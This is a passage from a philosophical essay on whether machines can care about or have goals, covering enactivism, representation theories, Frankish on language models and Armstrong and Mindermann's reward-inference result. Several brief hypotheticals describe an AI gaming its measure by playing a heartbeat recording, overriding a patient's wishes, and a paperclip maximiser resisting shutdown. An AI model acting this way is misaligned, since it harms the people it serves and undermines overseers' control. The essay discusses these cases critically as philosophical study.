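A more promising objective concerns the patient instead of the readings. If the computer represents the patient as separate from the monitor, and judges each plan by what would happen to her, it can work out that a recording would leave her dying. It would then pass the heartbeat test. A representationalist will add that the first computer didn't fail to care about its goal, since its goal was to produce a sound and it did.

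Spivak answers that no single objective covers everything a carer responds to. A computer whose goal was to keep the patient alive might keep her on a ventilator for years against her wishes. Someone who cared about her would at some point see that the goal no longer served her and change it.

A machine that was unsure of its objective could do much of what Spivak describes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about exactly what people want and treat instructions as evidence about it. Suppose the hospital computer assigns a 95% probability to the hospital wanting a living patient and 5% to it wanting only the sound. The recording then has a 5% chance of being what the hospital wants, while successful treatment satisfies the hospital either way, since a living patient also has a heartbeat. The computer therefore treats her, and it also has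 a reason to ask about the ventilator.

But the computer is uncertain about what the hospital wants, so it is guided by the hospital's wishes rather than the patient's good. If an administrator convinced it that only the ward's statistics mattered, it would have no reason to check on her. Engineers could instead make it uncertain about what is good for the patient. They would then have to specify what counts as evidence of her good, and the system could keep following that evidence even after the evidence, like the ward's statistics, no longer reflected her condition.

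Passing the test isn't enough for caring, since some heat-seeking missiles can tell a decoy flare from an engine and stay with the plane. Failing it isn't conclusive either, since a father may leave his daughter's test results unopened because he cares so much. The test is best at showing what a goal is about. A system that repeatedly abandons the patient for the measurement, when it could easily check, probably doesn't have a goal about the patient, let alone care about her.

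Spivak agrees that tracking something well isn't enough. He imagines a "careputer", an AI that takes responsibility for the servers it runs on. It would have to want the servers to be all right, so that their decay bothered it. Repairing the servers should also be easier for it than finding a way around that feeling. Spivak says he doesn't know how to specify this, and suspects it's the hard part. If May is right to take seriously the possibility of caring without any sense of loss, requiring that decay bother the AI may be too strong.

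Spivak is also confident that today's language models don't care, partly because they do poor work unless he watches them. This is weak evidence, since agents now often finish long software tasks on their own, and plenty of people do poor work on things they care about. His better evidence is that when a session with a model fails, the unfinished project stays on his mind and brings him back to it days later, while the model returns to it only if he prompts it to.

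### A bacterium and its sugar

The survival version of the view comes largely from the enactive approach to the mind. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo developed this approach, and their favourite example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. It swims straight for a moment, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The bacterium tumbles less often when the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so on the whole it drifts toward higher concentrations.

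Sugar is food only in relation to an organism that can use it. A bacterium uses sugar to rebuild its own membrane and enzymes, which then take in and break down more sugar. If this process stops for long enough, the bacterium falls apart. Enactivists conclude that sugar is good for the bacterium from the bacterium's own standpoint, and that this is the simplest case of something mattering to someone.

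Di Paolo saw a gap in this argument. A bacterium is either alive or not, so the fact that it maintains itself doesn't make one level of sugar better than another when it would survive both. For one level to be better, the bacterium must also be able to detect that it is drifting toward the limits of what it can survive, and respond. Things can then go better or worse for it long before it dies.

The delivery robot uses electricity but doesn't build itself out of it. If its battery runs flat, it sits in the corridor, and someone can recharge it a year later. Electricity is good for the robot only as petrol is good for a car, because its owners want it to run. On the enactive view, the robot's goals therefore really belong to its owners, however well it represents those goals. Enactivists tend to think that the bacterium, by contrast, has its goal without representing anything. Some roboticists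 have similarly thought that machines could act intelligently without inner models.

The bacterium would do badly on Spivak's test, however. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't use as food, because its receptors respond to them. It follows the signal without checking whether it is getting food. So if the enactivists are right, something can matter to a creature that can't distinguish it from the signal for it, and a hospital computer could make that distinction even if nothing mattered to it. Mattering in the enactive sense therefore differs from the caring that Spivak describes, though one may have developed from the other.

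### Machines that have to look after themselves

If things matter to organisms because organisms can perish, engineers might try building machines that can perish too, as Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019. They based the proposal on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal states within the range it needs to live. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the proposal as saying that a machine that had to keep its body within a viable range would gain a kind of vulnerability and an interest in preserving itself. *Need is All You Need* (2022), which Man and Damasio wrote with Hartmut Neven, adds that such a machine might have something like feelings, which would motivate its behaviour and help it evaluate what it does. A hedonic theorist of desire would consider these feelings the important part of the proposal.

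*Need is All You Need* also presents a network built on this idea. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, which is unaffected by what it classifies, this one stands in what the paper calls a "needful and vulnerable relation" to the things it sorts, so a wrong label has consequences for the classifier itself. The paper compares it to someone who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer while occasionally drinking one to stay at the right level of alertness. The aim was partly practical. A learner with needs may adapt better when the right labels change, because failing to notice the change would affect it.

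It is hard to say how much of this amounts to mattering. The delivery robot already has a standing order to keep its battery above 10 percent, and it interrupts deliveries to do so. That is a simple kind of homeostasis, but few people would say that the robot minds being low on charge. An enactivist will say that the robot isn't at risk, because a flat battery doesn't destroy it. Suppose an engineer adds a fuse that melts the robot's memory if the charge falls to zero. The robot can now perish, and its own behaviour prevents this. Yet it drives exactly as it did before, and it is hard to believe that the fuse made its charge, or the packages, start to matter to it.

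An enactivist can reply that the fuse only makes the robot destructible. Unlike the bacterium, the robot still doesn't make its own parts. This is a real difference, but the enactivist has to explain why making one's own parts creates a point of view when merely being destructible does not.

Even if the robot did mind about its battery, it might mind about nothing else. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) reports work on self-regulating agents that helped one another only when their internal states were coupled, so that one agent's condition affected the other's. An engineer could couple the delivery robot to the residents, for example by making a late parcel drain its battery. The robot would then hurry, but it would be just as content if someone disconnected the drain. A courier who cares whether a neighbour's heart medicine arrives wouldn't think that a pill to stop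 his own worrying had solved the problem.

### Cares made of smaller cares

*Desire homuncularism*, an abstract that builds on late work by Daniel Dennett and on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, argues that real caring has a structure that makes it much harder to disconnect than a single drain on a battery. Dennett spent most of his career arguing that predictable behaviour is enough for beliefs and desires, but in 2017 he suggested that genuine minds need parts that have simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. Desire homuncularism is the claim that complex desires about the world likewise consist of simpler desires.

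The abstract compares a corporation with a volunteer walking club. A corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but the club's aims change if it loses its two keen birdwatchers, because those aims were a compromise among what the members wanted. The members constitute the club's goals, whereas employees only serve the corporation's. Success is also harder to fake in the club. Someone could satisfy a profit motive by altering figures in a spreadsheet, but would have to fool every member to trick the club into thinking it had enjoyed a good walk.

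The series of caring parts within caring parts must end somewhere, and the abstract, following Deacon, ends it in physics. Some processes, left alone, use up what drives them and stop. Two such processes can hold each other back, so that both last longer than either would alone. Deacon thinks nature built purposes up from arrangements like this. Nothing in the account requires living material, so engineers could in principle build a machine with the same organisation.

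The comparison explains the heartbeat case well. A computer with a single measure of success is like the corporation, and a nurse is more like the club, since the recording would have to satisfy her sympathy, her professional pride and her fear of death. But having several goals doesn't guarantee that a system responds to what is actually happening. One convincing lie can fool a whole club, and a machine with fifty sensors and fifty separate targets might be very hard to fool and still not care about anything. The argument works only if the parts have goals of their own in some further sense, and its physical account of what having such goals consists in is its least developed part.

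*Desire homuncularism* describes the Go program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conatively bankrupt" means having almost no desires. The phrase comes from Frankish's *What are large language models doing?* (2024). Frankish reaches this conclusion without any theory of parts. He adopts Dennett's older view because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt. For example, to predict what ChatGPT will write about Honoré de Balzac's wedding, we have to credit it with believing that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By this standard, ChatGPT has millions of beliefs.

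Desires are different because, on Dennett's method, an interpreter should ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs. People inform and warn one another because they are social creatures who need cooperation. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to think it wants to inform anyone. He credits it with one desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text from an unknown source and must produce a cooperative reply. Similarly, a chess computer wants only to play chess.

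Frankish anticipates the objection that we could explain people's talk as a chat game too. He replies that their talk is connected to much else that they do, and that predicting all of it requires ascribing many more desires. That was a good reason for treating people differently from the chatbots he had in mind, but it is a weaker reason for treating them differently from language agents, which write that they will fix a file and then open it, edit it and test the result. By Frankish's own reasoning, an interpreter may now need to ascribe more than one desire to such a system. That leaves the claim about needs, and an interpretationist who cares only about prediction may wonder why a system must need something before we can usefully say that it wants it.

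Whether bankruptcy of this kind makes AI safer is also disputed. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down, while one that really cares is more likely to resist. In *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a 2026 blog post, Rousse instead treats indifference as a danger. His example is the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips because it cannot ask whether paperclips are worth making. This is a different kind of indifference, since the machine doesn't care whether its goal is worthwhile but pursues it relentlessly, and would resist being shut down if that meant fewer paperclips. Building a machine that could ask such questions is also risky, because a machine able to care may not care about the things we care about, a point Rousse credits to his friend Blake Elias.

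### How far caring reaches

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), co-written by the biologist Michael Levin, defines caring much more broadly. It uses "stress" to mean the gap between an agent's current state and its best state, and "care" to mean concern for relieving stress. On this view, an agent's caring reaches as far, in space and time, as the largest goals it can represent and work toward. A bacterium, with a little memory and prediction, can manage the sugar around it. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, but people can care about what happens after their own deaths.

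This brings representation back into a theory of what matters to an agent. The dog can't work toward an event two months off because it can't represent one, not because it lacks feeling or a life to lose. Doctor and colleagues don't treat representation as sufficient, since they hold that an agent cares about what it puts energy into despite setbacks. A language model may represent the climate in the year 2300 in some detail, but unless it works toward some future climate, the year 2300 is outside what it cares about.

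Doctor and colleagues also propose that caring extends to others when an agent uses the sensors that detect its own stress to detect someone else's, and then works to relieve that stress too. They reject any sharp line between systems with minds and systems without them, and their measure does not depend on what an agent is made of.

This definition is a useful measure of reach, but it counts too many things as caring. A program that plans worldwide container shipping for the next decade works toward goals far larger than any dog's, and changes its plans when storms close a port. If caring were only a matter of reach, the program would care more than a dog that waits by the door for its owner. Doctor and colleagues could say that the dog cares about fewer things but more deeply. They would then need an account of depth, which the definition doesn't supply because it explains care as *concern*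 for relieving stress, and concern is what needed explaining.

### Caring about what doesn't keep you alive

People care about many things that don't help them survive, such as stamp collections and dead languages, and some care about things that shorten their lives. A hunger striker may want political prisoners to go free more than she wants to live, and nobody can explain her behaviour as a larger-scale version of a bacterium's search for sugar.

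A survival theorist can hold that only a creature with a life to lose can want anything, even if some of its desires don't serve survival. This version fits the hunger striker, whose protest has force only because she can die. Enactivists add that living things develop other patterns they work to maintain, such as habits, friendships and roles. A person may then defend her standing as a poet much as a cell maintains its membrane. This brings the theory close to Haugeland's view that a way of life can die while the person lives on. But it also weakens the case against machines. If a pattern of activity can be worth preserving apart from the body's survival, a long-running agent with a reputation and years of records might come to have one, even without a metabolism.

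The deeper difficulty is the step from "the bacterium needs sugar to continue" to "sugar matters to the bacterium". A candle flame needs oxygen to continue, and its heat draws in fresh air, so it helps maintain the conditions it depends on. Yet oxygen doesn't matter to the flame. Di Paolo's addition excludes the flame, because a flame does nothing differently when it is about to go out. But a defender of the delivery robot could point out that engineers know how to build this kind of regulation. If the robot still has no point of view, regulation can't be what gives the bacterium one. If self-production is, we need a reason to think so that doesn't rely on already regarding living things as special. People may find the bacterium convincing because they are alive themselves and know what hunger is like, which a bacterium presumably doesn't.

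### Arguments from what machines lack

On both versions, machines have no desires because they lack something that desires require. Cappelen and Dever think that philosophers make this kind of argument too easily, and call the resulting exchange the Game of Lacks. Their first example, which concerns mattering, is Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that language models can't make assertions, because anyone who asserts something must be open to sanctions, and nothing can be a sanction for a system for which nothing is good or bad.

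One reply is that having goals doesn't require what machines are said to lack. Cappelen and Dever recommend checking any proposed requirement against the full range of human beings, since a condition that some people fail can't be necessary for something those people do. This test works well against the commitment version, as Jaworska's examples of children and patients show. It doesn't work against the survival version, because every human being who has wanted anything was alive. Showing that life isn't necessary would take a clear case of something that wants without being alive, and machines are the only candidates.

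Another reply accepts that goals need a subject to whom things matter, but holds that machines have one, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Cappelen and Dever argue for this by analogy. Suppose Smith has signed a confession to shooting Jones, and a sceptic objects that Smith doesn't own a gun, only on the evidence that fewer than half the people in the area own one. We should conclude that Smith has a gun. In the same way, if ChatGPT wants to answer our questions, and wanting requires that things matter to whoever does the wanting, we should conclude that things matter to ChatGPT. Cappelen and Dever accept this conclusion, and they think that, by default, deleting ChatGPT or training it on misinformation would make its "life" go worse. They answer the objection that nothing changes for a model when it fails by arguing that a person's life can go worse after her death if her projects collapse,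 although nothing else changes for her.

A dead person's projects can still matter to how her life went because they mattered to her while she was alive. Whether anything has ever mattered to ChatGPT is the point in dispute, so the example of the dead helps less than it seems to.

How far the reversed argument succeeds depends on the evidence that ChatGPT wants anything, and that evidence is mostly text. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, offers another explanation for text that seems to come from someone with a stake in things. When they asked the older model GPT-3 about strange experiences during the pandemic, it wrote that it had felt more anxious and had been having intrusive thoughts about the virus, though it had no body to infect. Durt and colleagues argue that people's experiences leave patterns in how they write, and that a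 model can rearrange those patterns into new text that makes sense to readers. On this account, the anxiety in GPT-3's answer came from the writing of people who had reason to be anxious.

Cappelen and Dever could answer, rightly, that explaining an output by patterns doesn't rule out a mind, any more than explaining a thought by neurons does. In the pandemic case, though, patterns explain the text and the explanation that a worried speaker produced it is almost certainly false, so similar text can't count as proof that a system has the states it expresses. ChatGPT's helpfulness is somewhat better evidence than GPT-3's anxiety, because developers trained ChatGPT to help across a huge range of conversations, and it acts on what it writes when they give it tools.

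Lemelin would reject the game's assumption that a system could have or lack caring while its other abilities stayed the same. He calls this an additive picture, and adapts an alternative from Matthew Boyle, who argues that reason changes what human perception is, rather than simply being added to the perception people share with animals. Lemelin thinks caring changes what reading is in the same way. On this view, a model that correctly answers every question about a novel produces the same answers as a reader by doing something different, not by doing most of what a reader does. The usual comparison with flight, which planes and birds achieve by different means, therefore begs the question, since it assumes that the model and the reader have achieved the same thing.

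This explains why success with the raincoat sentence didn't persuade Lemelin. But if identical answers can come from a different ability, further success at answering won't count in a machine's favour either, so he needs to say what a caring machine would do that an indifferent one wouldn't. His example of the biologist suggests an answer, since she is prepared to abandon the framework she works in, at some personal sacrifice, because the cells don't fit it. An experimenter could test whether a machine would abandon its framework by giving it a research programme that its own results slowly undermine and seeing whether it keeps producing the reports it was told to produce. It would be much harder to establish that the machine had sacrificed anything.

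## Why explanations by representation keep returning

Since the 1960s, philosophers and roboticists have repeatedly tried to explain intelligent behaviour without inner representations. They have often succeeded in particular cases, but explanations by representation have returned each time, usually because those cases left out some part of what it takes to have a goal.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began in 1965 by attacking symbolic AI, whose programs stored facts in a formal language and drew conclusions from them by explicit rules. His main complaint was that such rules can't settle which facts are relevant. Suppose the delivery robot stores thousands of facts about the building and meets a crying child on its way to door 12. It needs a rule for deciding which facts matter now. But whether that rule applies also depends on the situation, so the robot needs another rule to decide that,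 and so on. People seem to avoid this regress because they can see what a situation calls for. A good driver brakes before she can say why, and Dreyfus thought experts in general no longer follow rules.

This was a good diagnosis of why programs with hand-written facts never acquired much common sense. But it counts against only one format for representations. Othello-GPT learned from examples instead of hand-written rules, yet its activations represent the board. Dreyfus's view that experts see what the present situation calls for also doesn't explain how they plan holidays or imagine accidents they have never had.

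### Robots that used the world as their model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the same tradition by building robots. He was reacting to machines like Shakey, which researchers in California built around 1970. One program turned Shakey's camera images into logical formulas describing the room, and another used the formulas to make a plan. This worked in bare, carefully lit rooms with dark skirting boards and large coloured blocks. Brooks thought no robot could build such a complete model of an ordinary office, and that robots didn't need one because they could keep looking at the office.

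His group's robot Herbert, which Jonathan Connell built, collected drinks cans from people's desks and took them back to where it had started. Herbert kept nothing in memory for more than three seconds, and its modules did not send each other messages. When the laser scanner found a can, it steered the robot until the arm faced the can. The arm module got no signal from the scanner, so it monitored the wheels and started reaching when they stopped. The hand closed on anything that came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. To get home, Herbert used rules such as turning left after going south through a door, and it switched to a different set of rules when its fingers were holding a can.

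In the thin sense, Herbert had the goal of bringing cans home, but nothing inside it represented a can at home. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of this work that shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes him as rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine" while accepting that a robot could contain partial models of the world.

Herbert could do only one job, though. If someone had wanted the cans in the kitchen, an engineer would have had to write new turning rules. Another robot from the same laboratory, Maja Matarić's Toto, was more flexible. It wandered around offices, recorded the landmarks it passed and linked neighbouring ones into a network. To send Toto to a landmark, another part of the program activated that landmark in the network. The activation spread until it reached Toto's current position, where it indicated which way to go.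 Brooks emphasised that this map had no symbols and no central controller. But Toto headed for a place it couldn't see because a state inside it stood for that place, and representationalists need little more than that to make their case.

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems of this kind "representation-hungry". Solving them means dealing with things that are absent, imaginary or very abstract, so what the system can currently sense isn't enough to guide it. In their view, robots like Herbert had shown only that a system can solve easier problems without representations.

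A goal is usually about something that hasn't happened yet, but that doesn't make every goal representation-hungry. Herbert got cans to a place it couldn't see, and a bacterium drifts toward sugar it hasn't reached, because at each step something present determines what to do next. The argument for representation is stronger when nothing present signals the goal. Suppose a resident tells the delivery robot on Monday to use the service lift on Thursday, when the main lift will be out of order. Something in the robot has to preserve that instruction for three days. Critics reply that a changed disposition could do this, and that nobody has shown that theories without representations must fail in such cases. But if the robot can cancel this disposition on Wednesday, combine it with a new map or apply it to another lift, the disposition does most of what representationalists think a representation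 does.

### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder's example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century to keep their speed steady. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. An engineer could instead use a computer that measured the speed, compared it with a target, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve. The computer would need states that stood for the speed and the target, but van Gelder argued that the governor has no such states. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and a pair of equations describes this better than a series of steps does.

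Van Gelder (1998) summed up his general view in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* with the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", which he offered as a hypothesis that evidence could support or refute. In the same year, William Bechtel replied that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve uses the angle as a stand-in for the speed. A blogger who had long liked van Gelder's argument conceded in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might be partly right. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) showed in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* that one can even describe the governor as predicting the engine's behaviour and correcting its own errors. They took this as a warning that such a model may exist only in an observer's description.

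Even if Bechtel is right about the angle, nothing in the governor stands for the speed it maintains. That speed depends on things like the weight of the balls and the length of the linkage. So a device can steer toward an outcome without representing it, as Herbert did. But the governor can't slow the engine at eleven because a delicate job is due at noon. If someone bends the linkage and the engine runs too fast, the governor hasn't misjudged anything. Its owner can call the result a mistake only because the owner wanted a different speed.

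### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin made a more general attack in books published in 2013 and 2017. As Raleigh explains in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, they accept that people who use language have thoughts that can be true or false. They deny that basic minds or processes inside brains have content. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, but a correlation isn't a claim about the tree that could be false. Hutto and Myin think that nobody has explained, in terms a scientist could accept, how to get from correlations to content, which they call the Hard Problem of Content. They suggest that content arises when people in a community use public symbols and hold one another to norms for using them.

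This is a fair challenge to anyone who finds a correlation in a brain or a network and immediately calls it a representation, but it doesn't show that internal states never have content. Raleigh borrows an example from Dennett, in which a pocket calculator's numerals have meaning only because people use them to count. Saying that one part carries the one and another stores an earlier result is still very useful for explaining how the calculator works. Similarly, brain states might get their content from the practices of the person's community and still help explain what the person does.

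Hutto and Myin also argue that once we have described a neural state's structure, its content adds nothing to the causal explanation. Raleigh points out that someone could argue in the same way that physics leaves nothing for chemistry or economics to explain, a conclusion Hutto and Myin reject.

Hutto and Myin's view has the most difficulty with creatures that have no language but deal with absent things. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, discusses the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the rat is at particular locations. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together, and the rat uses this to calculate routes. Hutto and Myin have to say that the cells form a useful structure without content, even though it works very much like a map.

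### Explaining mistakes

If the delivery robot leaves a package for door 12 at door 21, the natural explanation is that it mistook 21 for 12. That explanation seems to require the robot to have a state that can be wrong. In a 2018 book on representation centred on such explanations, Shea argued that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails.

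Egan thinks we can explain mistakes without content. The robot has a state that normally occurs at door 12 and triggers unloading. This time a smudged number plate at door 21 caused the state, so the robot unloaded there. This explanation seems complete without any reference to what the state is about.

Egan also doubts that the facts about a system determine what its states are about. The state that makes a frog snap at flies correlates, in the frog's pond, with flies, food and small dark moving things. If the state is about food, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet makes a mistake, but if it is about small dark moving things, the frog is right. Shea prefers food, because getting food is the mechanism's task and the correlation with food explains its success most directly. Egan replies that all three correlations are equally real, and that the preference for a direct explanation comes from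 the theorist.

This reply is strong, but it relies on a standard of success. The smudged plate explains why the robot unloaded at door 21, but we call this a failure only because the robot's task was to deliver to door 12. In Egan's account, the standard comes from the ability the theorist wants to explain. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine has failed by its own standard needs to find that standard in the machine.

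### One policy, several goals

An interpretationist would look for that standard in the machine's behaviour, by taking the intentional stance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine it. They suppose that the observer knows the system's policy, π, which specifies what it would do in every situation, so that no further observation can help. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function R, which describes the system's goals, and a planner p, which reflects the system's skills and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) = π.

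Suppose that whenever the delivery robot is in the lobby with a package, it takes the service lift. At least three pairs fit:

| Reward for each lift | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Service lift 1, main lift 0 | It takes the option with the highest reward | Service lift |
| Service lift −1, main lift 0 | It takes the option with the lowest reward | Service lift |
| Both lifts 0 | It ignores the rewards and follows a fixed rule | Service lift |

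On one description the robot wants to take the service lift, on another it wants to avoid the lift but plans in a way that achieves the opposite of what it wants, and on the last it wants nothing. The robot's entire policy can be redescribed in the same way. The method also works for more plausible goals, because if a planner p and a reward R explain a policy, then −R explains it equally well when combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given.

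Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so by this measure we can't dismiss the perverse planner as needlessly complicated. The three pairs in the table are all about as simple as a pair that fits the policy can be. A short program can build each of them from the policy, and no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because the pair has to generate it.

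The true description of a person is probably longer, because it has to include both what she wants and exactly how her choices fall short of it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that any reasonable description of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones. Their proof that simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite requires only a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign are short, so it holds even if the conjecture is false.

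People still work out one another's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. Interpretationists can accept this, since Davidson's charity is one such assumption. But people have good reason to assume that other people are like them, and less reason to assume this about a machine that learned very differently.

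### Looking inside for the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system's algorithm could reveal its goal when its behaviour does not. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Her algorithm would distinguish them. If she wants money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards, which favour her, and calls when the chance is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates the chance from his behaviour, which suggests he holds the tens, and calls when it is below a half.

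This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" is an estimate of that chance, and as McDermott warned, programmers can call a variable anything. A brain has no labels at all, so we would have to work out what its states represent. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* compares this work to AI interpretability research and suggests that brain scans could help a little by showing how a brain handles particular concepts.

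Looking inside the delivery robot removes some of the ambiguity. If an engineer finds only a list of movements, one for each situation, the bottom row of the earlier table describes the robot well. But she can rule that row out if she finds a state for the destination, and changing it from 12 to 14 makes the robot work out a new route to door 14.

The perverse planner is harder to rule out. Suppose the robot's program scores every plan and carries out the one with the lowest score. We would naturally say that the robot wants a low score, but someone could insist that it wants a high score and is terrible at getting one. No further detail of the program would refute this. A representationalist can still reject it, because on that view a desire must tend to bring about what it is a desire for. The engineer doesn't find this assumption about wanting in the program, but it is much weaker than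 the assumptions people need to infer one another's goals from behaviour alone.

### From competence to a model of the world

Brooks said that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of goals unless its policy contains a model of the world too. The proof considers an agent that can observe the state of its surroundings completely and get from any state to any other. Someone gives it goals that each consist of a series of steps, such as reaching the lobby, then pressing a button, then reaching the third floor. A goal can also offer a choice between two such series.

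The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate of P, written P̂, whose error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

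If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth when n is 101, and within about 0.02 when n is 1,001. Agents that can manage longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose pressing the lift button opens the doors 80% of the time. The robot must press it 100 times, and chooses whether to aim for the doors to open at most r times or more than r times. If r is 70, a competent robot aims for more than 70, and if r is 90, it aims for at most 90. Richens and colleagues show how to tell from the robot's actions which alternative it is pursuing. If it switches when r reaches 80, the probability is about 80%.

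Richens and colleagues also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Herbert isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it had only one job. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 possible actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The original theorem doesn't cover agents that can see only part of their surroundings, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to them.

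The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Hutto and Myin could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that the agent has states with content. The term "world model" doesn't settle whether the agent has such states, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that researchers use the term for many different things and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

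The theorem also doesn't establish whether an agent desires anything. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with two familiar ones. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy. Their method derives a model from a policy and a goal, so an observer has to know what the agent is trying to do before using it. And because the agent pursues any goal it is given, its success doesn't suggest that it wants one outcome more than another. The agent is like the adviser in Christiano's objection to Soares, who would help with X today and Y tomorrow.

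### Whether content is only a gloss

Representations are also harder to dismiss now that researchers can read a neural network's internal states, alter them and see what the system does, as Li's team did with Othello-GPT. In Dreyfus's day, theorists mostly just postulated representations inside learning systems. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning from altered states can be circular, because researchers who test for a world model by expecting the system to adapt sensibly to the change may already be assuming that it has a model of causes.

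Deflationists can accept these experiments, because they object only to what researchers say about content. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* describes a mechanism in early vision that takes in light intensities and computes how quickly they change across an image. Scientists may say that one of its outputs represents an edge. Egan thinks their explanation is complete once they have described the computation and noted that, in normal surroundings, the output occurs when there is an edge. In her view, saying that the output represents an edge is a gloss, an informal description that helps theorists connect the mechanism to the ability they want to explain. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that representations are a useful fiction.

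A commenter on Egan's summary objected that scientists already describe the ability in terms of content, for example as catching prey, so content is there from the start. Egan replied that an explanation doesn't have to use the same terms as the description of what it explains. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies find it awkward that she treats the internal structures as real but their content as dependent on the theorist's purposes. One concern is that scientists may need to know what a pattern of activity is about before they can say where one structure ends and another begins.

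If Egan is right, "wants packages at door 12" and "wants yellow things at door 12" may be two glosses on the same state of the robot trained on yellow-labelled packages. But the engineer's purposes don't affect whether that robot takes a yellow cushion upstairs. Egan can say that the state's causes and effects determine this, and that content adds nothing. Shea responds that anyone who accepts those facts has accepted everything his theory requires, and is only refusing to use the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, but an engineer could predict what the robot will do without resolving it.

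In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that a state should be called a representation only if it functions as one. Being reliably caused by one thing and reliably causing another isn't enough. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge, but the pin doesn't represent the trigger. A map does function as a representation, because people use it in place of the terrain to work out where to go. Toto's network also meets Ramsey's standard, while the beam between Herbert's fingers is more like the firing pin. Some researchers share Ramsey's worry about the word. In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) hosted, Luis Favela asked whether neuroscientists know what they mean by "representation".

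Engineers can usefully apply Ramsey's demand to goals. The words "package at door 12" act as a trigger if they merely start a fixed routine in the robot, but they serve as a representation if the robot uses them to choose a route and check whether it has finished.

Garfield (2014), in *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, considers mental representation a metaphor and begins with Wilfrid Sellars's warning that metaphors can mislead as much as they illuminate. This metaphor can mislead because ordinary representations, such as maps and shopping lists, have readers. Researchers can sometimes read a goal from a network's activations, but that doesn't show that anything in the network uses it as a goal.

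## Whether a goal given by designers, training or a prompt can be a system's own

A machine may use a representation as a goal, but the goal still came from outside the machine. Programmers wrote the delivery robot's order, rewards shaped the learning robot's habits, and users type the sentences that language agents work on. Whether these goals are the machine's own, or it only carries them out for the people who supplied them, depends on how the goals got into the machine and what it does with them.

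### Goals from designers

Searle's claim that a program gets its intentionality from people rests on a thought experiment from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by shape, copies out the ones the rules specify and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but the man has no idea what any of it is about. The symbols mean something only to the people who wrote the rules and those who read the answers. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

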